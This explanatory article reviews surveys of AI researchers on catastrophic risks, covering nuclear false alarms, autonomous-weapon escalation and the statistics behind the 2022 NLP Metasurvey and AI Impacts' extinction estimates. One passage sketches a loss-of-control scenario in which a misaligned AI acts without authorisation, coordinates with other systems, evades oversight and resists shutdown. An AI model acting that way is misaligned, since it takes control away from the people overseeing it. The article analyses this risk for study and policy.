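# Surveys of AI researchers on catastrophic military outcomes, and their use in policy debate

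## What counts as a military catastrophe caused by AI, and how researchers are surveyed

Surveys of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers are questionnaires sent to people who build or study AI systems, usually to learn what they expect and fear from the technology. Some questions concern disasters on the scale of a major war. The answers are widely cited outside the research world, especially a 2022 result in which 36 per cent of language-technology researchers agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. People cite such figures in arguments about military AI, although the statement those researchers agreed with also covers catastrophes that involve no army or weapon.

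Reports of these surveys tend to treat three different outcomes as one. An AI system could misinform leaders and lead them into a war by mistake. Weapons that choose their own targets could escalate or spread a conflict. AI could also cause a disaster as large as a nuclear war without involving armed forces. A respondent may think one of these likely and another absurd, and a single percentage cannot show which.

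### War by mistake

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, communications, people and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and order their use. Machines in these systems have raised false alarms for decades. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at the US Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent the alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

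In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) traced the alarm to one faulty integrated circuit. The circuit was in equipment at NORAD, the US–Canadian warning command, that constantly sent a test message to the other command posts. The message normally showed zeros for the number of attacking missiles, but the circuit was randomly changing some of them to 2s. Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong because the satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers didn't fit the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were receiving different numbers.

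People worry that AI could start the same sequence of events as the circuit did, although the circuit had nothing to do with AI. A system produces false information, people believe it and have only minutes to check it, they act, and the other side reacts. In 1980 the sequence stopped after people believed the information, though the engines were already running.

AI could make the early steps more likely. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that engineers would have to train a launch-detection algorithm on simulated data, because there is no large record of real nuclear attacks. Officers might then accept its output without critical scrutiny, a tendency called automation bias. SIPRI (2025), in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, expects this bias to grow as systems become harder to interpret.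 Errors can also enter from outside NC3, through ordinary intelligence work, as with the false report about a Chinese ship that Lillis and Cohen described in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, adds that leaders may not know that AI has shaped the information they are looking at.

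Sources disagree about how much AI is already in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Shanahan, a US Air Force lieutenant general, sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into NC3. In the same month, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, described AI as a long-standing part of it. The disagreement is partly about what counts as AI. Mishra and Reiner include rule-based software that identifies a missile launch and passes it to a human for validation, which many people today would simply call a computer program. But they also include Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that fuses data from more than 300 sensors into one picture, which is harder to dismiss as ordinary software. The boundary of NC3 is also blurring. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*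 (2026), a US Defense Department strategy for linking its command networks, in which AI helps to interpret incoming information, includes nuclear command.

There are also solid reasons to doubt that AI will cause such a catastrophe. Horowitz notes that militaries want their systems to work, that leaders dislike giving up control over escalation, and that faster detection could give leaders more time to think. RAND researchers quoted in ABC News's *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) concluded in 2025 that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards. They added that this could change if states brought AI into the decision-making chain.

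All five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have also committed to human control, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. A human is "in the loop" when the system needs a person to select and authorise each target, and "on the loop" when a person can only step in to stop it. However, the states have not agreed on definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and a human in the loop offers little protection if that person believes a false account of the situation. SIPRI sees the danger more in losing the conditions for good judgement than in removing people.

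### Weapons that widen a war

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Most of the concern is about what happens when two sides have many of them. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which states hand control of large drone fleets to AI because it coordinates them faster than human operators can. Leaders who want to look tough program stricter defence rules into the fleets. A drone then crosses a line, the other side's fleet responds automatically, that response crosses a deeper line, and so on.

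The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law uses the term "flash war" for this, by analogy with the flash crash, a sudden market collapse caused by trading algorithms reacting to one another. The analogy fits the speed of such a conflict well but the remedies less well, because an exchange can suspend trading for everyone at once, while no equivalent authority can halt two armies.

A fast conventional war could turn nuclear in several ways. Horowitz describes leaders who fear losing before they can make a reasoned decision, and so adopt riskier arrangements in advance, such as launching on warning of an attack or authorizing local commanders to fire. SIPRI adds entanglement, where nuclear and conventional forces share systems. The same US satellites, for example, warn of both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, so a strike on a shared system can look like the opening of a nuclear war. Autonomous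 systems might also hunt for the mobile missile launchers and submarines that let a state retaliate after being hit (its second-strike capability), and a government that expects to lose those forces has a reason to use them first.

These technical claims are also open to dispute. Horowitz argues that locating a mobile launcher at one moment is not enough to destroy it, since it will have moved by the time a strike arrives. SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to stay relatively secure in the near term but thinks smaller ones may become more vulnerable.

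AI weapons could also lead to catastrophe more slowly, without a malfunction or a runaway exchange. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) argues that a side with these weapons can start a war and lose fewer of its own people, so wars may become more frequent even if each kills fewer soldiers. A researcher who worries about this is making a judgement about politics. Many of these wars would also be far smaller than a nuclear war.

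### Disasters that need no army

A nuclear-scale catastrophe is a disaster at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, whatever its cause and whether or not it involves nuclear weapons or armed forces. The term covers both a nuclear war that begins with a false alarm and a pandemic caused by a pathogen that a person used AI to design. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the pandemic case as harm without any misbehaviour by the AI itself.

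Loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot stop or reverse, could also cause such a catastrophe. In outline, developers train a system whose goals differ from the ones they intended, and people give it access to computers, money or machinery because it is useful. The system acts without authorisation, perhaps together with other systems, and evades oversight. By the time anyone notices, they can no longer shut it down. Some researchers regard this as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. An existential catastrophe would be worse than a nuclear-scale one, since many people could survive even an all-out nuclear war.

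Surveyors can also set a numerical threshold for a catastrophe. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, did this in its 2026 survey of national-security professionals, *AI and the Future of National Security*, which defined a catastrophe as at least 10 million deaths, again without naming a weapon.

An AI-caused nuclear war would be a nuclear-scale catastrophe, so anyone who thinks such a war is plausible should also agree that an AI-caused catastrophe on that scale is plausible. If respondents are consistent, the share who think the war is plausible can be no larger than the share who agree about the catastrophe. The survey results don't show how much smaller it might be, and they give no information about smaller military disasters, such as a border war between drone fleets.

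### How a researcher survey works

Surveyors first choose a target population, the group they want to describe, such as everyone who published two papers at certain conferences. They then compile a contact list, often from the addresses printed on papers, and send each person an invitation and usually a reminder or two.

Suppose the target population is 10,000 people, the surveyors find working addresses for 8,000 and invite them, and 800 finish the questionnaire. The response rate, the share of those invited who answer, is 10 per cent. If the surveyors also count another 400 people who stopped halfway, it is 15 per cent. Either figure is legitimate, so a response rate is hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated.

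A low response rate does not by itself make a result wrong. The trouble starts when those who answer differ in their views from those who do not, and the error that follows is non-response bias. For a yes-or-no question its size among the people invited is

error = (1 − r) × (A − N)

where r is the response rate, A the percentage of respondents who agree, and N the percentage of non-respondents who would have agreed. If r is 0.10, A is 40 and N is 20, the error is 18 points: the survey reports 40 per cent when the truth is 22. If N is also 40, the error is zero, however few people answered. The difficulty is that nobody observes N. The margin of error that newspapers print beside a poll (about three points either way for 800 answers) covers only the luck of who happened to land in a random sample, and does nothing about this.

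Four kinds of question recur in surveys on AI and catastrophe:

- Agree or disagree: "AI could plausibly cause a disaster as bad as a nuclear war."
- Give a probability: "How likely is it that AI will cause at least 10 million deaths by 2050?"
- Name your greatest worry: "Which of these risks from AI concerns you most?"
- Support or oppose a use: "Should armed forces use AI to help detect missile launches?"

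Survey questions about likelihood, plausibility, concern and policy measure different things. A researcher who puts the chance of disaster at 2 per cent may still agree that it is plausible, may worry more about disinformation, and may favour using AI in missile warning because tired humans also make mistakes.

Survey questions that ask for a probability produce a range of answers, which reports then reduce to a single figure. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. If five people answer 1, 2, 5, 10 and 82 per cent, the median is 5 per cent and the mean is 20 per cent. Most of that mean comes from the one person who answered 82. Headline writers can choose either figure, since neither is the single correct one. The median gives the middle respondent's answer, while the mean can be raised substantially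 by one very high answer.

### What AI researchers are in a position to know

Policymakers ask AI researchers because they have little other evidence. AI has never started a nuclear war, so there is no historical rate to calculate. Horowitz says it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about how better algorithms will affect nuclear stability. Researchers know how AI systems fail, for instance in situations unlike their training data, and they have views about what is coming next. But Horowitz writes that elite AI researchers disagree about how quickly advances will come, citing a 2017 survey of AI experts.

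For war by mistake, it helps to split the probability into the parts that different people know about:

P(war by mistake) = P(false warning) × P(leaders believe it) × P(they strike)

with each term after the first conditional on the one before. The early-warning record shows how far apart these terms can be. NORAD spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater's inquiry that equipment faults sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year. In 1979 alone, officers held 78 conferences to evaluate detections that might have meant a threat to North America. Yet by October 1980 they had never once convened the final conference, the one that brings in the president.

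An AI researcher can say something useful about the first term. The second depends on psychology and organisations, which Horowitz expects to shape nuclear risk more than the technology does. The third depends on who may order a launch, how quickly the weapons can fly, and what a state has said it will retaliate against, which a computer scientist has no particular reason to know. Specialists disagree about some of these points. SIPRI writes that a Chinese launch may need the approval of a collective body, while AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* places the authority with the chairman of the Central Military Commission alone. Specialists also can't simply calculate the answer because, according to Shanahan, no current model or simulation captures the whole nuclear command enterprise in a real crisis.

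Nuclear doctrine matters much less in loss-of-control scenarios, and the behaviour of trained models matters much more, so AI researchers are probably the closest thing to specialists that anyone could survey. But whether people could shut down a runaway system would depend partly on who was monitoring it and who had the authority to act, which training in machine learning does not cover.

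## The 2022 survey in which 36 per cent called a nuclear-scale catastrophe plausible

The 36 per cent figure comes from the NLP Community Metasurvey, which eleven researchers, mostly at New York University and the University of Washington, ran in May and June 2022. NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of AI behind machine translation and chatbots. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reported the results that August. A later peer-reviewed version (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) lists the survey's weaknesses much more fully.

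The survey's designers mainly wanted to find out where NLP researchers were wrong about one another's opinions. They took the idea from the PhilPapers Surveys, in which philosophers state their views and guess how their colleagues will answer. They drew up 32 statements on questions people in the field were already arguing about, such as whether language models understand language and whether most NLP research is of dubious value, then tried the wording on about 26 people and revised it. Only one of the statements, Q3-4, was about catastrophe.

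Of the 480 people who completed the questionnaire, 327 belonged to the target population, defined as people with at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. The published percentages cover these 327, who make up about 5 per cent of that population.

### A measure of size, with no cause given

In Q3-4, respondents had to say whether AI or machine-learning systems could plausibly make decisions that lead to a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". The war is only a measure of scale. The statement mentions no weapon, army or government, and Michael and colleagues did not ask respondents how they thought such a catastrophe might happen. When they suggest reasons for concern, they cite Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and two technical papers on AI systems that behave in ways their designers did not intend, none of which is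 chiefly about weapons.

The paper's shorthand for the result is "AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe". Respondents saw only the full statement, but some still took it to be about nuclear war. Michael and colleagues summarise comments in which some respondents called an AI-caused nuclear war ridiculous, because nobody would ever hand an AI the "big red button". Others thought that a mistake by an AI serving as even a minor indicator could be catastrophic if international tension were high enough. The false alarm of 1980 was similar, but a faulty circuit caused it rather than an AI.

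The two groups' views are compatible. A person can be sure that no government will let an AI launch missiles and still worry that an AI will misinform the people who can launch them. The commenters presumably gave opposite answers because they imagined the AI in different roles. Disagreement based on the red button also doesn't show whether an AI could cause a catastrophe of that size in some other way.

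### What the 36 per cent is a percentage of

Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. The authors left out a neutral option to make people consider which side they were on. They told respondents with only a slight leaning to pick a weak answer, and gave "depends, leaning negative" as an example of weak disagreement. People who could not choose a side could answer "insufficiently informed on the issue", "question is ill-posed" or "prefer not to say".

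The published percentages leave those three answers out:

share agreeing = (agree + weakly agree) ÷ (agree + weakly agree + weakly disagree + disagree)

The 36 per cent is a share of the respondents who either agreed or disagreed, and excludes those who gave one of the "other" answers. On every statement, fewer than 20 per cent of respondents gave an "other" answer, and on three-quarters of the statements fewer than 10 per cent did. The number who agreed with Q3-4 is therefore between about 94 (29 per cent of all 327 respondents), if 20 per cent gave an "other" answer, and about 118, if nobody did.

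It is hard to say how many of the 36 per cent agreed outright, because Michael and colleagues drew the split between "agree" and "weakly agree" as a coloured bar, with no numbers printed for this statement. They did give numbers when they asked about an "NLP winter" within ten years, meaning that funding and jobs fall by at least half. Of all respondents, 30 per cent agreed but only 7 per cent chose the full "agree", so more than three-quarters of that agreement was weak. The proportion may have been quite different for catastrophe, but the authors warn that their totals, which include the 36 per cent, probably count many people who do not hold the opinion strongly.

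### What respondents expected their colleagues to think

After each group of statements, respondents answered meta-questions, in which they predicted what share of the target population would agree with each statement. They chose from five bands (0–20 per cent, 20–40 per cent and so on), and the average prediction was calculated from the midpoints of those bands. For Q3-4 it was 37 per cent, one point above the actual result. The table compares this with the other three statements about major risks and artificial general intelligence (AGI), and with the statement that respondents misjudged most. AGI usually means a system about as capable as people at most mental tasks, but the survey did not define it, and respondents were told to use their own definition.

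| Statement, in brief | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Automation through AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| AGI and its risks and benefits should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Recent large models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a nuclear-scale catastrophe this century | 36% | 37% |
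| Scaling up existing methods will solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |

The average prediction for Q3-4 was right, but probably not because NLP researchers knew exactly how divided they were about catastrophe. The average predictions for eight other statements also fell between 35 and 38 per cent, while actual agreement with those eight ranged from 30 to 51 per cent. Respondents seem to have guessed in the high thirties for almost any view they took to be in the minority.

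Individual predictions were also much less accurate than the averages. When respondents were grouped by how confident they said they were, even the most accurate group missed by 18.5 points on average. Those who said they were completely confident did worst, missing by 20.9 points.

The predictions could also be used to weight the answers. Some forecasting methods give extra weight to an answer that proves more popular than people predicted, on the theory that well-informed people know they are in a minority. Michael and colleagues mention this rule and note that its record on future events is mixed. On Q3-4, the predicted and actual results differ by one point, so the rule gives no reason to favour either answer.

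### Who agreed, and what else they believed

Among women, 46 per cent agreed, as did 53 per cent of people who considered themselves members of an underrepresented minority in NLP, compared with 36 per cent of all respondents. If each group gave "other" answers at about the usual rate, about 33 per cent of respondents who were not women agreed, and about 30 per cent of those outside the minority group.

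These groups are small, with 81 women and 85 minority respondents. Even for random samples of this size, the margin of error would be about 11 points either way. The groups probably overlap too, since respondents decided for themselves whether they counted as a minority and two-thirds of the sample were men. The differences were statistically significant in the authors' tests, but the correlation between minority status and agreement is weak (0.19, where 1 would be a perfect match).

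Michael and colleagues suggest that these respondents may be more pessimistic because AI has already done disproportionate harm to groups like theirs. The questionnaire did not ask for reasons, so this is a guess. If it is right, some of the extra agreement may come from general distrust of how people will manage the technology and have little to do with any particular route to a nuclear-scale catastrophe.

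Respondents who agreed with one of the four statements about AGI and major risks were more likely to agree with the others. The paper shows these correlations as a shaded grid without numbers, but it describes some of the overlaps. For example, 23 per cent of respondents thought AI might transform society but denied that AGI should be a priority.

Some respondents who called a nuclear-scale catastrophe plausible were still optimistic about their own field. Overall, 87 per cent of respondents agreed that NLP research would have a good effect on the world in future. Of these, 32 per cent also called such a catastrophe plausible, compared with 60 per cent of those who disagreed. The authors put the share of all respondents who held both views at 23 per cent.

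The 23 per cent figure doesn't quite fit the others, because 32 per cent of 87 per cent is 28 per cent. The most likely explanation is that it is a share of all respondents, including those who gave "other" answers. If so, roughly one respondent in six gave an "other" answer to at least one of the two statements.

The authors also used principal component analysis, a method for finding sets of answers that tend to vary together. One set, labelled "Concern about Fast Progress", is mainly about AGI, recent steps towards it and revolutionary change. Agreement with Q3-4 was not among that set's five strongest elements, but it was among the five strongest in another, "Deep Learning Pessimism", along with the beliefs that most NLP research is dubious, that research on explaining models is on the wrong track, and that NLP will not do good in future.

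This suggests that some of the 36 per cent were worried about unreliable systems that people trust too much, while others may have been worried about extremely capable ones. It is only a hint, since the pessimism set explains 5.2 per cent of the variation in the answers, and the paper advises against using these sets to reason about individuals.

### Is 36 per cent an underestimate?

Q3-4 attracted a lot of critical comments. Some respondents wrote that all-out nuclear war was far too strong a comparison, and that they would have agreed with a milder statement. Michael and colleagues infer from this that more than 36 per cent of respondents are "seriously concerned about negative impacts of AI systems".

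More than 36 per cent of respondents are probably seriously concerned about AI, but that is a much broader group than the one Q3-4 measures. A researcher who thinks AI might cause a disaster that kills a million people, but nothing on the scale of a nuclear war, is seriously concerned and should still disagree with the statement. The respondents who commented about nuclear war therefore answered accurately when they disagreed, and their comments do not show that more than 36 per cent consider a nuclear-scale catastrophe plausible.

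The objection to the word "decisions" is a better reason to think the figure is too low. Some respondents said that AI systems have no agency, and that any AI "decision" results from human choices about training data, design, testing and deployment. Someone with this view might expect AI to be involved in a catastrophe and still disagree with Q3-4, or might call the question ill-posed and be excluded from the percentage. Deliberate misuse raises the same problem, because if someone uses AI to design a pathogen and then releases it, a human made the decision.

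This matters for nuclear war in particular. The 36 per cent who agree with Q3-4 should be an upper limit on the share who find an AI-caused nuclear war plausible, but this objection makes that limit less secure. If a president ordered a strike because an AI system had reported an attack that wasn't real, some respondents would call that the president's decision and disagree with the statement, even if they found the scenario plausible. The authors do not report how many people raised this objection, or how those people answered.

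Other features of the statement probably made agreement more likely. The most important is the word "plausible", which Michael and colleagues acknowledge could mean anything from merely possible to likely. That some optimists called catastrophe plausible is some evidence that respondents took the word to mean merely possible. Michael and colleagues suggest that many of these optimists did not think catastrophe likely, but allow that some may have thought it likely enough to worry about and still expected the benefits to be larger.

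Surveyors can avoid this problem by asking for a probability, which makes it clearer what respondents are agreeing to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 40 per cent of surveyed national-security professionals saw at least a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, with a threshold of 10 million deaths, by 2050. Their answers are not comparable with the NLP researchers', because 10 million deaths is a far lower bar than an all-out nuclear war.

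The time limit was also generous, since "this century" allowed more than 75 years for the catastrophe to happen. *Nuclear-level catastrophe*, a 2023 post on the futurist blog dw2, suggested that a question about a shorter period would have been better. Powerful AI is more likely to arrive over a longer period, but if it arrives soon, research on making it safe is more likely to be immature. The post also proposed going back to respondents to ask for their reasons, which would have shown how many were thinking of nuclear weapons, and letting them reconsider their answers in further rounds.

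The speed at which people answered is another concern. The instructions said that the questionnaire would take about 20 minutes. It had 32 statements and asked for a prediction about each, which leaves less than 20 seconds per answer, even before the questions about the respondent's career and background. Michael and colleagues worry that people in a hurry may have replaced a hard question with an easier one, such as whether AI will soon make the world very strange. They also suspect that some people answered partly to side with a known camp in the field. Either habit could raise or lower the result, depending on the respondent's general attitude to AI.

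The 36 per cent figure is probably lower than the share of NLP researchers who were seriously worried about harm from AI of any kind. It is more likely too high as a measure of how many saw a nuclear-scale catastrophe as a serious prospect, because a person had to believe very little to agree weakly that one was plausible. How much too high depends mostly on what respondents meant by "plausible", which they were not asked.

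### An answer from before ChatGPT

Respondents took the survey about half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Michael and colleagues discuss the large language models GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, which was weeks old when the survey opened. GPT-4 was out by the time the peer-reviewed version appeared in July 2023, and the authors added a note that opinions might have changed.

Nobody appears to have put the same statement to NLP researchers since. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), itself a survey with 155 respondents, lists five surveys of the field published between 2023 and 2026, of which the Metasurvey is the earliest and largest. The later ones mostly cover narrower topics. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, covers researchers' beliefs about the technology itself and deliberately distinguishes itself from surveys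 that ask for predictions of AI's impact.

The closest survey to a repeat is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), in which 77 per cent of AI experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This does not show a rise from 36 per cent, because the survey sampled a different population, used a five-point scale and asked what researchers should be concerned about. That question is closer to the Metasurvey's statement on AGI as a priority, with which 58 per cent already agreed in 2022. In the 2025 survey, 43 per cent also agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Since 77 and 43 add up to 120, at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements.

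## Surveys that ask for the probability of catastrophe

The NLP researchers could agree that a catastrophe was plausible without saying how likely they thought it was. The longest-running survey that asks AI researchers for probabilities is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

The 2024 results do not seem to be out yet. Grace promised them in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey, which still lists them as "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) uses AI researchers' 2023 estimates for comparison. The latest available figures therefore date from October 2023, and opinion may have changed since. At that time, 35 per cent of researchers wanted AI progress to be slower than it was. *AI researchers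 sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems, though the two surveys may have reached quite different people.

### How a probability question works

A median probability and the result of an agree-or-disagree question are both percentages, but they measure different things. The Metasurvey's 36 per cent is a share of respondents. A median of 5 per cent is the probability that the middle respondent gave, so it does not mean that one researcher in twenty expects a catastrophe.

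Surveyors can also report the share of respondents who gave a probability of at least, say, 10 per cent. The same answers can then be summarised as both "researchers put the risk at 5 per cent" and "nearly half of researchers see at least a 10 per cent risk".

### The 2023 questions and answers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before the survey, about 15 per cent of those contacted. A peer-reviewed version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues appeared under the same title in October 2025.

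Nearly all respondents saw two questions that mentioned extinction. In one, they had to assume that machines would at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"), and then divide 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

The other question came at the end of the questionnaire and had three versions. All of them began "What probability do you put on" and described the same outcome: "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This is close to what people usually mean by an existential catastrophe. Only the cause and the time limit varied:

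- The general version named "future AI advances" as the cause.
- The loss-of-control version named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
- The 100-year version also named "future AI advances", and added "within the next 100 years".

The survey software randomly assigned about half of the respondents to the general version and about a quarter to each of the other two. Random assignment makes the three groups alike on average, so a large difference between their answers has to come from the wording.

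| Version | Answers | Median | Mean | Width of the middle half of answers | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points | 51% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points | 41% |

The answers vary widely. In the general version, the middle half of them spans 19 percentage points. Since the median is 5 per cent, that range must start between 0 and 5 per cent and end between 19 and 24 per cent. So about a quarter of respondents answered roughly 20 per cent or higher, and their answers raise the mean to three times the median.

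Grace and colleagues write that the respondents in the last column gave "greater than 10%", but the label on their chart is 10 per cent or higher. The chart must be right, because if 51 per cent of people had answered above 10 in the loss-of-control version, the median would also have been above 10, and it was not. Many people pick 10 because it is a round number, so the difference between the share who answered above 10 and the share who answered 10 or higher could be large.

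The median probability given for extinction because people cannot control AI is twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general. This is odd, because the first is one form of the second and so cannot be more likely. The means differ by 3.2 points, and with groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. Respondents evidently reacted to the description in front of them rather than working out a total risk and taking a portion of it, and they gave higher numbers when the description included a mechanism.

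The 100-year limit made much less difference. The mean answer with the limit was close enough to the general version's mean that chance could explain the difference. Either respondents expected most of the danger to come within a century, or they paid little attention to the limit.

In the question with five outcomes, the median probability for "extremely bad" was also 5 per cent, the mean was 9 per cent, and 38 per cent of respondents gave it at least 10 per cent. Grace and colleagues found the same median in 2016 and 2022. The mean fell from 14 per cent in 2022 to 9 per cent in 2023. But over the same fourteen months, the date by which researchers saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved earlier, from 2060 to 2047.

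In 2023, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. A respondent who answers 5 per cent may therefore expect AI to go well overall.

The figures also depend on who was asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an adapted version of the general question, put to people who had chosen to attend a talk at Harvard. Their median answer fell in the 40–60 per cent band. They picked from bands instead of typing a number, and they answered more than two years later, but their answer was probably higher mainly because people who are worried about AI risk are more likely to attend a talk about it.

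### Concern about named scenarios

About half of the 2023 respondents (1,345) also said whether each of eleven scenarios deserved no, a little, substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. False information such as deepfakes ranked highest, with 86 per cent choosing substantial or extreme concern, followed by manipulation of public opinion at 79 per cent.

Two of the scenarios that come closest to war tied at 73 per cent. In one, AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. In the other, authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations. Neither is really about war. The dangerous groups are presumably terrorists or criminals, whose virus could cause a nuclear-scale catastrophe with no army involved, and the rulers are acting against their own people. A government that is secure at home might be more willing to fight abroad, but the respondents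 were not rating that.

In a third scenario, a powerful AI system with the wrong goals causes a catastrophe, for example by developing and using powerful weapons. It ranked seventh of the eleven by the share of people who chose extreme concern. Grace and colleagues list autonomous weapons among the topics their survey covered, and this scenario seems to be the closest of the eleven to that topic. But it is about loss of control, so it does not cover an autonomous weapon that starts a war by doing exactly what its owners want.

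The ratings also can't be converted into probabilities. As the researchers point out, a scenario may worry people because it is likely or because it would be terrible, and the answers don't show which. Deepfakes probably ranked highest because they already existed.

### Do the questions assume the answer?

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects that the questions assume an existential-risk outlook. The objection is partly about who is asking them. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the survey alongside effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat comparable to nuclear weapons, and cites critics who think this preoccupation distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. A similar but milder concern led O'Donovan,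 Gurakan and colleagues (2026) to survey more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* They suspected that a public debate full of extreme promises and threats might not represent researchers.

Dietterich's objection has some merit. "Permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" is a concept from the literature on existential risk, and a researcher who thinks it confused can say so only by answering zero or skipping the question. The NLP researchers, by contrast, could call a question ill-posed. To answer the question with five outcomes, people must assume that machines will one day do everything better than humans. Some respondents also read a short version of Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI will follow its instructions literally and miss what people wanted, or of the argument that AI research done by AI could speed up explosively. They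 rated the argument without reading a case against it.

Grace responds to this kind of criticism in her FAQ, though she does not name Dietterich. She says half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction. Her team tested the questions by having people talk aloud while they answered. Four differently worded questions about extinction or similar outcomes all produced medians of 5 or 10 per cent.

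The last of these points is weaker than it looks, because all four questions share the outlook that Dietterich dislikes, and if that outlook raises the answers, it could raise all four. The point about order is better, but it doesn't apply to the other half of the sample, who were asked about extinction earlier. The research team has published the anonymised data, so someone could compare the two halves and also check whether reading Russell's argument raised people's answers to the extinction question at the end.

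The questionnaire let respondents express scepticism. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55 per cent chose "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". If respondents had felt pushed towards alarm, fewer would probably have chosen those answers.

Annoyed sceptics may also have quit the survey partway through, leaving a more worried sample. Grace answers this objection convincingly. In 2023, 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the final page. She considers a worst case in which the 5 per cent who left early were the least worried, and another 5 per cent, also the least worried, skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5 per cent. The calculation doesn't account for sceptics who never opened the survey.

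Grace says the numbers are rough guesses and that nobody should treat them as reliable forecasts. She values them because they disprove the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. The results do support that much, whatever one thinks of the wording, because researchers in a sceptical field would have given a great many answers of zero.

She also concedes that it is unclear which outcomes respondents have in mind. Some wrote comments about disasters other than extinction, and she suspects that literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability. A report that "AI researchers see a 5 per cent chance of extinction" therefore misstates the question and may also misstate the answers.

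### Whether 5 per cent means 5 per cent

People are bad at estimating small probabilities. Someone who thinks a disaster is barely possible may write 5 per cent because it feels small, when 0.01 per cent would be closer to what they believe. In a 2023 study, Karger and colleagues showed some college graduates examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to give the risk of extinction from AI in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who were asked in the ordinary way.

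AI Impacts gives several replies. Grace argues that a person who wants to express a minuscule chance in whole numbers would write 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would write 5. Many respondents gave 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and these are unlikely to be attempts at a tiny number too. As far as she knows, researchers have seen the lightning effect only once. Even if it is real, the lower answers may not be more accurate, since an example about lightning might lead people to push their estimates too low. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of very capable machines also gave numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those of respondents who had not, whereas their numbers should be lower if careful thought shrinks the estimate.

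The argument from the high answers is the strongest, but it supports the mean better than the median. In the general version, 53 per cent of respondents answered below 10 per cent. If all of them really meant zero, the median would drop to zero, while the mean would fall by at most 5.3 points, from 16.2 to about 11 per cent. The finding that a large minority of researchers see a substantial risk therefore doesn't depend on taking small answers literally, although the headline median of 5 per cent does.

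People with practice at forecasting give lower numbers than AI experts. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent. The AI experts in the same study put it at 3 per cent, about eight times as high. Even if the superforecasters are right, the risk would be larger than most governments accept from a technology.

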